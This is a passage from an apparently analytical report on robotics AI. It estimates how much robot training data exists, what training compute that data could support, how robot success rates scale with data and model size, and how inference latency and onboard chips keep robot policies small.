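Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, went further still, with 100 million tokens. Under an earlier recipe, loss fell to 3.35 at 1e19 FLOP and then rose with more compute. When they adjusted weight decay and learning rate to the size of each run and added ensembles, loss was 3.27 at 1e19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 1e20. The larger figure is about 33,000 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass over the data. The increase from 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP lowered perplexity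 by about 7%.

At least for text, a limited supply of data does not set a hard limit on useful compute. Repeating data works almost as well as adding fresh data for about four passes. Returns shrink quickly over the next dozen passes, but can stay slightly positive for several more orders of magnitude with careful training. These experiments used small datasets, and *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that the number of useful passes grows with dataset size. A company with hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings may therefore be able to repeat them more often than the text experiments suggest.

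Some evidence on repeated data also comes from outside language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) studied models that identify the particles behind sprays of debris in a collider. Training on repeated data took about ten times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the loss eventually levelled off or rose. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) tested a formula for repeated data on vision and scientific models as well as language models. According to the formula, developers should buy less data and repeat it more as its price rises. Robot recordings cost far more than web text, so robotics developers have good reason to make more passes over their data than language developers do.

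### Where robot recordings come from

Developers have four main sources of real-world recordings, and the cheaper ones tend to contain less of what a robot needs.

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Potter considers the method's main strength to be how closely the data match the robot's abilities. But every recorded hour takes an hour of both a robot's and a person's time. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and only a fraction of the recordings end up useful for training, as Potter understands it. Collecting data in realistic places adds more work. For the public DROID collection, 50 people gathered data across three continents. Davison, in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, reports that one researcher spent much of the project driving robots in rented vans.

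Wearable devices and handheld grippers let people record training data without a robot. *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (Mitchell, 2026) traces Generalist's approach to a project by the Toyota Research Institute, Columbia University and Stanford University, in which people did chores while holding a gripper with a camera attached. They could work in ordinary kitchens at close to normal speed. Generalist says that teleoperation produces slower and less fluid movements, though it has an obvious interest in the comparison. A model trained on these recordings still has to learn to control an actual robot, but this seems to take surprisingly little data. Engineer Samantha Castellanos told Mitchell that when Generalist adapted its model to new tools such as a screwdriver and a peeler, it collected between 2 and 80 hours of human recordings for each, plus 4 to 80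 minutes on the robot.

Ordinary video of people is potentially the largest source and needs the least equipment. The University of Maryland's HumanEgo system learns from first-person video recorded with smart glasses, after removing the human arm from the picture. Carnegie Mellon University's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes a system that can use any video focused on a person handling an object. But a camera doesn't measure how hard someone grips, as Hao-Shu Fang, a professor at the University of Maryland, told Davison. Fang's collection, RH20T, includes force, sound and touch data for more than 110,000 robot sequences, many of them showing tasks such as plugging in a cable. Karl Pertsch, a robotics researcher at UC Berkeley and Stanford, also doubts that human video will be enough, because he says fine control depends on details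 that only robot data contain.

Finally, developers can pool the data they already have. For Open X-Embodiment, 21 institutions combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot into one public collection of about 2,000 hours. According to Pertsch, they did this within a few months around 2023, when the largest research datasets contained a few tens of hours. Reuse costs almost nothing, and most robot policies built on vision-language models now train on at least part of the collection. However, most of its recordings come from controlled laboratories, and pooling is a one-off gain unless the institutions keep recording.

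### How fast the collections are growing

Generalist has the largest disclosed collection. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, Generalist had over 500,000 hours. That increase of 230,000 hours in five months averages nearly 11,000 a week, consistent with the reported rate. At that pace, the collection would reach about 900,000 hours in December 2026. In August, the company said it could search 1,891,392 scenes, but it did not say how long they were.

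Scale AI, a data supplier, is the nearest rival with a published total. It told Davison that it had collected more than 100,000 hours in less than a year, using both teleoperators and robots that record on their own.

The two totals are not quite comparable. Generalist says its pretraining data come entirely from devices that people wear or hold, with none from robots. A count of robot hours alone would therefore exclude the whole collection.

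Wearable devices also make it easier to speed up data collection. Generalist reported using thousands of devices and robots in November 2025. If it had 2,000, each would need to record only five hours a week to produce 10,000 hours of data. Longer shifts could raise the rate several times over without more devices or robots, if the company could find enough people and enough new tasks for them.

### From hours to FLOP

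Half a million hours is 1.8 billion seconds. The compute this data can use depends on how many tokens represent each second of recording. A low assumption is 100, which allows one token for each of the 100 movement commands GEN-1.5 produces per second and none for the video. A high assumption is 1,000, somewhat more than the estimate above of about 800 tokens a second for DreamZero's settings with three cameras.

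The table applies C ≈ 0.3D² to the disclosed collections.

| Collection | Hours | One pass at 100 tokens a second (FLOP) | One pass at 1,000 tokens a second (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000 | 1.6e17 | 1.6e19 |
| Scale AI | 100,000 | 3.9e20 | 3.9e22 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 2.8e21 | 2.8e23 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 1e22 | 1e24 |

For the largest collection, the compute-optimal model would have 9 billion parameters at the low token rate and 90 billion at the high one. Training a correspondingly larger model on four passes over the data would raise the compute to about 1.6e23 FLOP at the low rate and 1.6e25 at the high one. Grok 4's training compute, 5e26 FLOP, is still 3,200 times the first figure and 32 times the second.

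To use 5e26 FLOP in a single optimal pass, a developer would need about 230 times as much data at the low token rate (113 million hours) and 23 times as much at the high rate (11 million hours). At 10,000 hours a week, collecting the data would take more than 200 years at the low rate and about 20 years at the high rate. The task looks manageable at the high rate, since 5,700 people recording full-time could produce 11 million hours in a year. Training on the data four times would cut the hours needed to a quarter.

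Generalist's training speed gives a rough estimate of the compute it may have used. In November 2025, its system could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, or about 60,000 hours. At that speed, one pass through 500,000 hours takes just over eight days, and eight months of training would cover 14.6 million hours. If GEN-1.5 trained at this speed throughout, it went through its data roughly 15 to 30 times, depending on how fast the collection grew. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the largest for which the company published scaling results with GEN-0, the total would be 2.2e23 or 2.2e24 FLOP at the two token rates. Both the speed and the size are guesses for GEN-1.5, but the results overlap with the range of 7e23 to 7e24 FLOP estimated by assuming 100 to 1,000 chips. The company therefore seems to have enough chips to train on all its recordings many times.

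The calculation applies only to models trained from scratch, which most robot policies are not. DreamZero's 500 hours of robot recordings come to about 1.4 billion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal training run of only 6e17 FLOP. NVIDIA used at least 16,000 times as much compute. It could do so because the model's 14 billion parameters had already been trained on general video, and the robot recordings were needed only to adapt them.

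Kim and colleagues found that this kind of further training can work well with small datasets. They trained eight copies of a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters on repeated passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the copies scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than a single copy trained with standard settings on the full 73 billion tokens. Smaller training batches accounted for part of the gain. A robot policy built on a good video model may benefit from repetition in a similar way, but learning to move differs more from watching video than one kind of text differs from another.

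### Why the text ratio may not fit video

The weakest part of the calculation is the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because robot video is much more repetitive than text. A camera pointed at a kitchen counter records almost the same picture many times a second, so most of the tokens are easy to predict from earlier ones and teach the model little.

Token counts can be misleading because they depend on camera resolution. Doubling the height and width of every image produces four times as many tokens, so by the formula the same recordings could use 16 times the compute. The two columns of the table also cover identical recordings and differ only because they assume different numbers of tokens per second.

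Redundant data probably need more tokens per parameter than text does. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' work, points to evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text, which fits this reasoning. An optimal pass over D tokens at r tokens per parameter uses 6D²/r FLOP. If r were 200 for robot video, half a million hours could use only 1e21 or 1e23 FLOP, and a run of 5e26 FLOP would need 720 or 72 times as much data, respectively.

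Other considerations favour a lower ratio of training tokens to parameters. Generalist found that a GEN-0 model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving during training, while models with 6 billion and 7 billion continued to improve. The company suspects that physical skill takes a larger model than earlier robotics research assumed. A developer can also cut uninformative stretches from recordings, which leaves fewer but more informative tokens. Generalist says it can predict how best to divide compute between model size and data for a given task, but it has not published the ratio.

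Hours are also an imperfect measure, because five hundred hours of folding the same shirt will not teach a robot to open a jar. Generalist compared eight mixtures of pretraining data from different suppliers and collection methods, and prediction error on dexterous tasks differed by about 5% between the best and the worst. It concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

### Is robotics still short of data?

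Generalist announced in November 2025 that robotics is "no longer limited by data", but many others disagree. Epoch AI had earlier called scarce data a key constraint on robot manipulation, based on correspondence with experts and public commentary. All of that commentary came before Generalist disclosed its 270,000 hours, and some of it compared Open X-Embodiment with the much larger text collection behind GPT-2, a 2019 language model. But in 2026, after the disclosure, Carnegie Mellon University still described data collection as one of the field's biggest bottlenecks, and in October Potter called the source and quantity of robot data a key problem.

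Part of the disagreement is about who has the data. A university group can't use Generalist's recordings unless the company shares them. If the group relies on Open X-Embodiment instead, it has 250 times fewer hours of data than Generalist, and by the formula it can use about 60,000 times less compute.

For Generalist, the claim is partly right. Its smallest GEN-0 model ran out of capacity before it ran out of data, and the company can add more hours of data in a week than Open X-Embodiment contains. At the high token rate, its collection could support a run several times larger than the estimate for GEN-1.5. But in its own scaling law for robot tasks, error falls as pretraining data grows. The company has also kept collecting data and shipped thousands of recording devices to new regions, which it would have little reason to do if it already had all the data it could use.

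Under every assumption here, robotics has too little data to use as much training compute as frontier language models. Even the most generous case, four passes over the data at 1,000 tokens a second, leaves a 32-fold gap in compute. Closing it would take nearly six times as many hours of data as Generalist had in April 2026, or almost 60 times as many at the low token rate. Pertsch expects the supply to change most once robots do paid work, because work that customers already pay for would then produce data as a by-product.

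## What more data and compute have bought in robot performance

Companies that pay for more recordings and longer training runs expect their robots to fail less often. Many studies have measured how failures or prediction errors decrease as developers add data, parameters or training compute. Most varied the data and very few varied compute, so the evidence is strongest for data.

### Pooled results from 327 papers

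For *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sebastian Sartor and Neil Thompson searched 327 papers for experiments that reported a robot's success rate at several scales. They fitted each experiment that had at least three data points with the formula

error rate = (A/X)^α + E

where X is the amount of data, parameters or compute, α is the exponent, A is a constant and E is the floor. The table gives their average exponents and the share of removable error that would remain after a tenfold increase.

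| What the experiments increased | Number of fits | Mean exponent | Removable error left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 53% |
| Data, tested on familiar tasks | 15 | 0.389 | 41% |
| Data, tested on unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.155 | 70% |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 57% |
| Compute | 24 | 0.141 | 72% |

These averages are only a rough guide. All 24 compute fits come from one paper, which varied how long small policies trained. Its largest run used 1.1e19 FLOP, about 9,000 times less than the robotics training of GR00T-N1.5. Many of the other fits use three or four data points, and a formula with three adjustable constants can match three points almost perfectly. Some of the fitted floors are below zero, which would mean a success rate above 100%. The averages also leave out the 13% of fits with exponents outside the range from 0 to 1, so they would exclude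 an experiment in which robots got worse with scale.

Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models, whose exponents are between 0.05 and 0.1. However, the language exponents describe errors in predicting text and the robot exponents describe failed attempts at tasks, so the two aren't really comparable. The robot results are also hard to compare with each other because the papers used different robots, tasks and definitions of success. Still, robots in the pooled results usually improved with scale, with diminishing returns. The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%, so most of these robots were still far from reliable.

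### Variety and volume

An early experiment helps explain why more data improved performance less on unfamiliar tasks. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained single-task policies and tested them with new objects in new places. Performance followed an approximate power law in the number of training objects and environments, with exponents between 0.45 and 0.84. They found no clear power law when they added demonstrations but kept the objects and environments fixed.

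A likely reason, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, is that robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. For one task, arranging a computer mouse, Lin and colleagues predicted that a policy would need 1,191 combinations of environment and object to score 0.99 out of 1 in new settings. They had only six data points for each fit, so such a long extrapolation is uncertain. But 1,191 combinations is a modest number for a company that records in thousands of homes and workplaces.

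### GEN-0

Generalist was the first company to report scaling results from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. It pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different portions of its data, then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks at once. The tasks included building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. On all 16 sets, the versions with more pretraining data were better at predicting the next movement in recordings they had not seen. Generalist describes the relationship as

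L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the prediction error on a task set, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted for that task set. The company uses the formula to estimate how much pretraining data would bring the error on a customer's task down to a given level. Unlike the formula used for language models, this one has no floor. It implies that enough data would remove all error, which cannot be true of recordings of people, who don't always move the same way in the same situation. The law must therefore flatten somewhere, but the fit can't show where.

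Generalist tested its GEN-0 models on a long task that it had kept out of training entirely. The 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving with extra compute, but the larger models were still improving at the end of the experiment, which is evidence that they could improve further. Generalist calls the smaller model's stall ossification and notes that researchers had seen it in language models only at around 10 million parameters. The results don't show how much compute the models used in FLOP, because Generalist plotted compute relative to the 7-billion-parameter model's total.

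Generalist also tested the models on real robots, using evaluators who did not know which model was controlling the robot. With 5.6 hours of task recordings, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. Pretraining therefore reduced the need for task data, but the best results, up to 99% on some tasks, still came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task recordings.

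### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

By April 2026, GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data per task to reach an average success rate of 99%. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same tasks, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining averaged 19%. These averages match those of the three tasks for which Generalist gives separate results: folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. On vacuum servicing, success rose from 2% without pretraining to 50% with GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. GEN-1 was also faster, assembling a box in about 12 seconds instead of 34.

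The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, since both versions were GEN-0 models. The Toyota Research Institute found a similar benefit in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, with policies trained on a single task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. The number of trials makes this one of the most reliable results in the field, but the study compared pretraining only with no pretraining, so it does not show how the benefit grows as pretraining increases.

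The increase from 64% to 99% is much harder to attribute to scale. Generalist's dataset roughly doubled between the two models. If failures had fallen at the average rate in the meta-analysis, doubling the data would have reduced them from 36% to about 30%, but they fell to 1%. GEN-1 also used more compute, by an undisclosed amount, and Generalist credits better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. The company adds that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that others would need an even higher success rate to be useful.

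After more than eight months of pretraining, GEN-1.5 could attempt a new task from a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without any further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and ten gradient steps (small adjustments to the model's parameters), the average rose to 83%. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of gradient steps.

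Generalist AI describes the tasks as simple and short, so 83% here is not a decline from GEN-1's 99%. The company had not specifically trained the model to learn from single demonstrations and attributes the ability to pretraining. It also says it does not yet see where the improvement will level off. However, it changed the architecture and algorithms several times during the run, so the continuing fall in error is not due to additional compute alone.

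### Success rates in unfamiliar rooms

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Xiaomi researchers pretrained a 5-billion-parameter policy on different fractions of 20,000 hours of recordings made with handheld grippers. They then gave each version the same further training on robot data and tested it on four household tasks, including storing shoes and packing a bag. The policies had been trained on these tasks, but in different rooms and with different objects.

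Without pretraining on the recordings, the robot succeeded 26% of the time. Pretraining on 2,500 hours of them raised this to 53%, 10,000 hours to 69%, and 20,000 hours to 75%. Across those three amounts, the failure rate fell from 47% to 31% to 25%, close to a power law with an exponent of 0.3. That exponent is about the average for data in the meta-analysis and twice its average for unfamiliar tasks.

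The result gives a rough idea of how much closing the compute gap might improve robot performance. Because usable compute grows with the square of the data, an exponent of 0.3 for data corresponds to about 0.15 for compute. To use 1,000 times the compute, Xiaomi would need 32 times the data, or about 630,000 hours, somewhat more than Generalist had in April 2026. If the trend continued, failures would fall from 25% to about 9%. Reducing them to 1% this way would take about 40,000 times as much data. The estimate extrapolates from three success rates, and changing any of them by a few percentage points would change it considerably. Still, it suggests that scaling up pretraining alone, at least with Xiaomi's methods, would make these robots much better but not dependable.

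Larger models helped too. With all 20,000 hours of pretraining data, the success rate was 61% for the 2-billion-parameter version, 75% for the 5-billion version and 79% for the 10-billion version. Prediction error varied less with model size than with the amount of data, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* identifies data volume as the main bottleneck. The smallest model still limited the robot's performance, much as Generalist's 1-billion-parameter model had.

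Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, also used up to 20,000 hours of recordings, in their case from teleoperated robots. On 25 real tasks, success rose steadily as they increased pretraining from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. But on a broader set of 100 tasks, their best model completed only 17% of its attempts, even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task. The strongest competing model completed 13%. On a different set of tasks in simulation, their best model succeeded 87% to 89% of the time.

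The difference between 75% in Xiaomi's tests and 17% here, after similar amounts of pretraining, is mostly due to the choice of tasks. Single success rates from different laboratories are therefore a poor guide to which model is better. The upward trends are more informative. Two separate groups found that performance was still improving at 20,000 hours of data, less than a twentieth of what Generalist has collected.

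### Adding compute without adding robot data

Neither of these experiments isolated the effect of training compute. *RoboJEPA* (2026) comes closest, with a scaling law for world models, which predict how a scene will change as a robot moves. It fits several candidate curves to the lowest prediction error achieved at each compute budget by models of 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then selects the curve that best predicted the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. No single size was best at every budget, so a developer with more compute should also train a larger model. Similar laws guided investment in language models, but this one covers only prediction error.

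As with text, more training can make a model worse unless the dataset is large enough. When Xiaomi pretrained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours of data, error on new recordings fell and then rose, and the researchers stopped those runs early. With 10,000 or 20,000 hours, it fell throughout. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 2-billion-parameter humanoid model trained on recordings of people. All versions trained for 100,000 steps, and the more data a version had, the later its error reached its lowest point.

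Using more compute to pretrain a robot's vision-language model can also improve the robot's performance without new robot data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached the same small action network to pretrained vision-language models of different sizes and trained only the action network, on identical demonstrations. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters had success rates of 43% to 46%, while a 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 55%. On a real robot, the DeepSeek version plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for a 2-billion-parameter version.

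Performance stayed flat from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, so larger pretrained models may not bring steady gains. The gain at 552 billion may come partly from differences other than size, since the smaller models belong to other families. But if the gain holds up over more than ten attempts per model, robots can benefit from frontier-scale pretraining even when their own data stay the same.

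### When lower prediction error does not help

Many scaling laws in robotics, including the one for GEN-0, describe how well a model predicts recorded movements. Controlling a robot is harder, because each small mistake changes what the robot sees next and can lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket, then compared their errors on unseen demonstrations with the results of 930 trials on a real robot arm.

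Training on more demonstrations lowered error and raised the success rate. But within each kind of policy, error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success at all. Comparing different kinds of policy by their error was misleading, because the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. This mismatch arose partly because each policy's error covered a different length of movement.

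That policy failed mainly because the arm never left its resting position, which happened in 96% of its trials. The demonstrations began with a short idle period, and when Cowling removed it from the training data, success in matched runs rose from 5% to 49%. A test on recorded demonstrations can't reveal this fault, because the person in the recording always starts moving eventually. For one of the other policies, error did predict success well in trials where the arm moved.

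This was one task on a cheap arm with small datasets, so it does not refute the results from Generalist or Xiaomi, which both included tests on real robots. It does show that a falling error curve is weak evidence by itself, and that cleaning up the data can achieve more than a large increase in data or compute.

Precise work exposes another limit. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots to insert a peg into a hole and varied the clearance between them. With 10 millimetres of clearance, the failure rate fell with the number of demonstrations with an exponent of 0.72, so ten times the data removed about 80% of failures. At 4 millimetres the exponent was only 0.19, and ten times the data removed about 35%. They describe the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate as

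log N = m/(P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the finest precision the system can reach. As P approaches c, the required data grow without bound. For peg insertion, c was 2.35 millimetres. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered this limit. On such a task, a developer who is close to the limit would do better to buy a sensor than to buy more recordings or chips.

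### Which tasks robots can do reliably

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed how close robots were to doing 14 tasks without human control. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer (coping with new objects, places or tasks without extensive retraining).

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
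| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

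Eleven of the tasks are industrial or household jobs that involve handling objects. Only one of them, warehouse picking, had reached production, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that it is more than 99% reliable. But a warehouse can be arranged around its robots, and purpose-built systems already do this kind of work well. The success of warehouse picking is therefore poor evidence that scaling up general robot policies helps, because developers mainly use those policies for the harder tasks lower in the table.

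The review identifies transfer as the main bottleneck for these harder tasks. Physical Intelligence, for example, showed a robot unlocking a door with a key. The robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. A factory can accept such a narrow skill if the same part arrives in the same position all day, but a conventional machine will often do that job better. People at home buy new pans and move the furniture, and few would want to retrain a robot each time.

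Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but speed matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day or fold laundry while its owner is out. Laundry was one of the few tasks with good evidence of transfer to new settings. A Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, although the company reported success rates ranging from 95% on T-shirts and shorts to 75% on harder items such as jeans.

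Results since February suggest two ways scale could ease the bottleneck. With more pretraining data, Xiaomi's robots performed better in unfamiliar rooms, so scale can improve transfer directly. GEN-1.5 makes transfer matter less, because a customer could retrain the robot by showing it each new task in a few minutes. Reliability remains a problem with both. At GEN-1.5's average success rate of 83%, a robot that performs a short task 500 times a day would fail 85 times, and someone would have to be there to correct the failures.

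## How running costs and speed keep models small

Robots and scientific simulations often need a model to answer within milliseconds or to give millions of answers, which favours small models. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters N times the number of training tokens D (C ≈ 6ND), so a cap on N limits how much compute a developer can use well, however much data and money there is. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training takes about 120N² FLOP. Most frontier robot policies in 2026 have between 5 billion and 14 billion parameters, which corresponds to 3e21 to 2.4e22 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute was about 21,000 times the larger figure.

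### Why larger models run more slowly

To run a model, a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory and do the arithmetic. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimate the time T for each operation in a robot policy as

T = max(FLOP needed / chip speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

On Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's leading computer for robots, reading from memory usually takes longer than computation. The memory delivers about 270 gigabytes a second, so reading 14 billion parameters once, at two bytes each, takes about 100 milliseconds. Many policies also refine their movements over several passes, and each pass reads part of the network again.

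The table gives Jiang and colleagues' estimates for π0 and for three larger versions they invented for the comparison. The RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card, and the B100 is a data-centre chip.

| Parameters | Runs per second, Jetson Thor | RTX 4090 | B100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19.0 | 32.2 | 314.4 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 8.0 | 73.6 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | out of memory | 39.7 |
| 81.3 billion | – | – | 9.6 |

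The predicted speeds are upper limits. A carefully tuned version of π0 reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed on an RTX 4090. *rMuscle* (2026) measured π0.5, a successor to π0, at 13.4 runs a second on a Thor with a caching method that was 1.4 times faster than the best existing software.

A model's speed depends on its size and on how many passes it makes to produce an output. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) found that a small policy ran more slowly than π0 because it needed 100 refinement passes to π0's four.

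### Predicting several movements at once

Robots need commands much more often than these models can run. π0.7 sends most of its robots 50 commands a second. Producing them one at a time would leave 20 milliseconds for each, so the model predicts 50 at once. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new prediction, so the model runs only two or three times a second. Jiang and colleagues estimate that predicting 250 commands at once instead of 50 increases the total delay by only 11%.

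The robot also keeps moving while the model computes. DreamZero predicts 48 commands, or 1.6 seconds of movement, and Ye and colleagues aimed for a delay below 200 milliseconds so that each new prediction would arrive well before the old one ran out. But the robot then acts on an outdated view of the scene, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds when training π0.7. *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times* (McLeod, 2026) describes another method for overlapping computation and movement.

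Delay grows roughly in proportion to model size, so a robot that can tolerate a delay of 240 milliseconds instead of 20 can use a model about 12 times larger on the same chip. Leading policies already take advantage of this, so the range of 5 to 14 billion parameters already includes this gain. Predicting even further ahead would make robots slower to react when something slips or a person steps in the way.

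### Chips and power on the robot

A data-centre chip would be fast enough for a larger model, but a robot can't easily carry one. According to Chiam and colleagues, a single chip from Blackwell, NVIDIA's current data-centre generation, draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A humanoid robot stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and normally draws a few hundred watts in total. By their figures, the chip would drain the battery in about an hour and a half with the robot standing still, not in minutes as they say, but that is still far less than a working day. A Thor draws 40 to 130 watts and has about a tenth of the computing power of a B200, a Blackwell chip.

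Memory speed can matter more than computing power. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) compares a Thor with an RTX 5090, a 575-watt graphics card. The Thor is slightly faster at arithmetic, but its memory is less than a sixth as fast. The theoretical minimum delay for the rover's policy is 340 milliseconds on the Thor and 108 milliseconds on the RTX 5090. The policy actually took 225 milliseconds on the RTX 5090, so it would probably also exceed the theoretical minimum on the Thor.

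Developers with huge numbers of chips accept the same limits. Google DeepMind built the policy in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) on its small Gemma models so that the policy could run locally.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Some developers split the policy into parts that run at different speeds. Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid with a 7-billion-parameter planner that interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. The planner condenses its interpretation into a list of numbers, and an 80-million-parameter controller uses the latest list to produce 200 commands a second. Each part runs on its own low-power chip on the robot. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third network, with 10 million parameters, which runs 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced.

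| Policy | Parameters | Runs per second | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02, balance | 10 million | 1,000 | On the robot |
| Helix, controller | 80 million | 200 | On the robot |
| Helix, planner | 7 billion | 7–9 | On the robot |
| π0.7 | 5 billion | 2–3 | One H100, off the robot |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | 7 | Two GB200s, off the robot |

Separating planning from fast control allows a larger model for planning, but not for fast control. π0.7 extends this separation by running its 14-billion-parameter image model only when the instruction changes or four seconds have passed. A planner that runs this rarely could be much larger and could start from a model trained with much more compute. The fast networks have to stay small, so training them with anything close to frontier compute would make little sense.

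### Training a small model for longer

A developer who can't enlarge a model can still train it on more data. This is most attractive when the model will be used heavily, because a smaller model saves compute every time it runs. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Suppose 1,000 robots each run a 5-billion-parameter policy three times a second for 20 hours a day, with 800 tokens per run, as Jiang and colleagues assume for π0. In a year they would use 6e23 FLOP, about as much as NVIDIA needed to train GR00T-N1.5, including inherited compute.

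The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for text gives an idea of how much a model can gain from longer training. With exponents of 0.35 and 20 tokens per parameter, half of the removable error comes from the model's limited size and half from limited data, and training on more data reduces only the half that comes from limited data.

| Training compute | Error left, same size and more data | Error left, size and data both increased |
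|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 10× | 72% | 67% |
| 100× | 60% | 45% |
| 1,000× | 54% | 30% |

If a developer keeps the model the same size, the first tenfold increase in training compute reduces error almost as much as it would with a larger model. The second tenfold increase still helps, but the third achieves little. Even unlimited data would leave 50% of the original error. A developer who could enlarge the model would reach that level with about 50 times the original compute.

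Longer training could therefore make reasonable use of up to 100 times more compute. At that limit, a 14-billion-parameter model would take 2.4e24 FLOP, still about 200 times less than Grok 4, and 28 trillion tokens. General video might supply that many tokens, but Generalist's 500,000 hours of data come to at most 1.8 trillion. The constants behind this estimate come from text, so the limit for robot data could be higher or lower.

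### Distillation and fewer passes

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal signals of another (the teacher). *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (Jo, Jang et al., 2026) uses distillation to avoid DreamZero's slowest step, generating video. The teacher is a video model that receives present and future frames of a recording. The student, DREAMFREE, receives only the present frame and is trained to predict the teacher's internal signals. On the robot, DREAMFREE needs one pass through its 14-billion-parameter video network, then a few through a much smaller action network.

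DREAMFREE ran 11 times a second on H200 chips, 17.8 times faster than DreamZero in the same comparison. But Ye and colleagues had already run DreamZero 7 times a second on two newer chips, and DREAMFREE was less than twice as fast as that. They had cut the time per prediction from 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds by splitting work between chips, using less precise numbers and reducing the refinement passes from 16 to one. DREAMFREE succeeded in 32 of 50 real-robot trials and DreamZero in 28.

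In simulated kitchens, enlarging DREAMFREE's video network from 5 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the success rate from 59% to 72%. The smaller version reached 69% after training on additional video, so more data provided much of the same gain. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter policy that beat the previous best open model on a simulation ranking with less than half as many parameters.

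These methods remove delay, and developers can use the time saved to run a larger model. But they don't yet show that a small student can match a far larger teacher. DREAMFREE's video network is as large as its teacher. Multiverse Computing compressed π0.5 to 42% of its size, and the compressed model matched a full-size teacher in simulation, according to Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an article on a machine-written site. Both results are far from fitting the abilities of a 500-billion-parameter model into 5 billion parameters.

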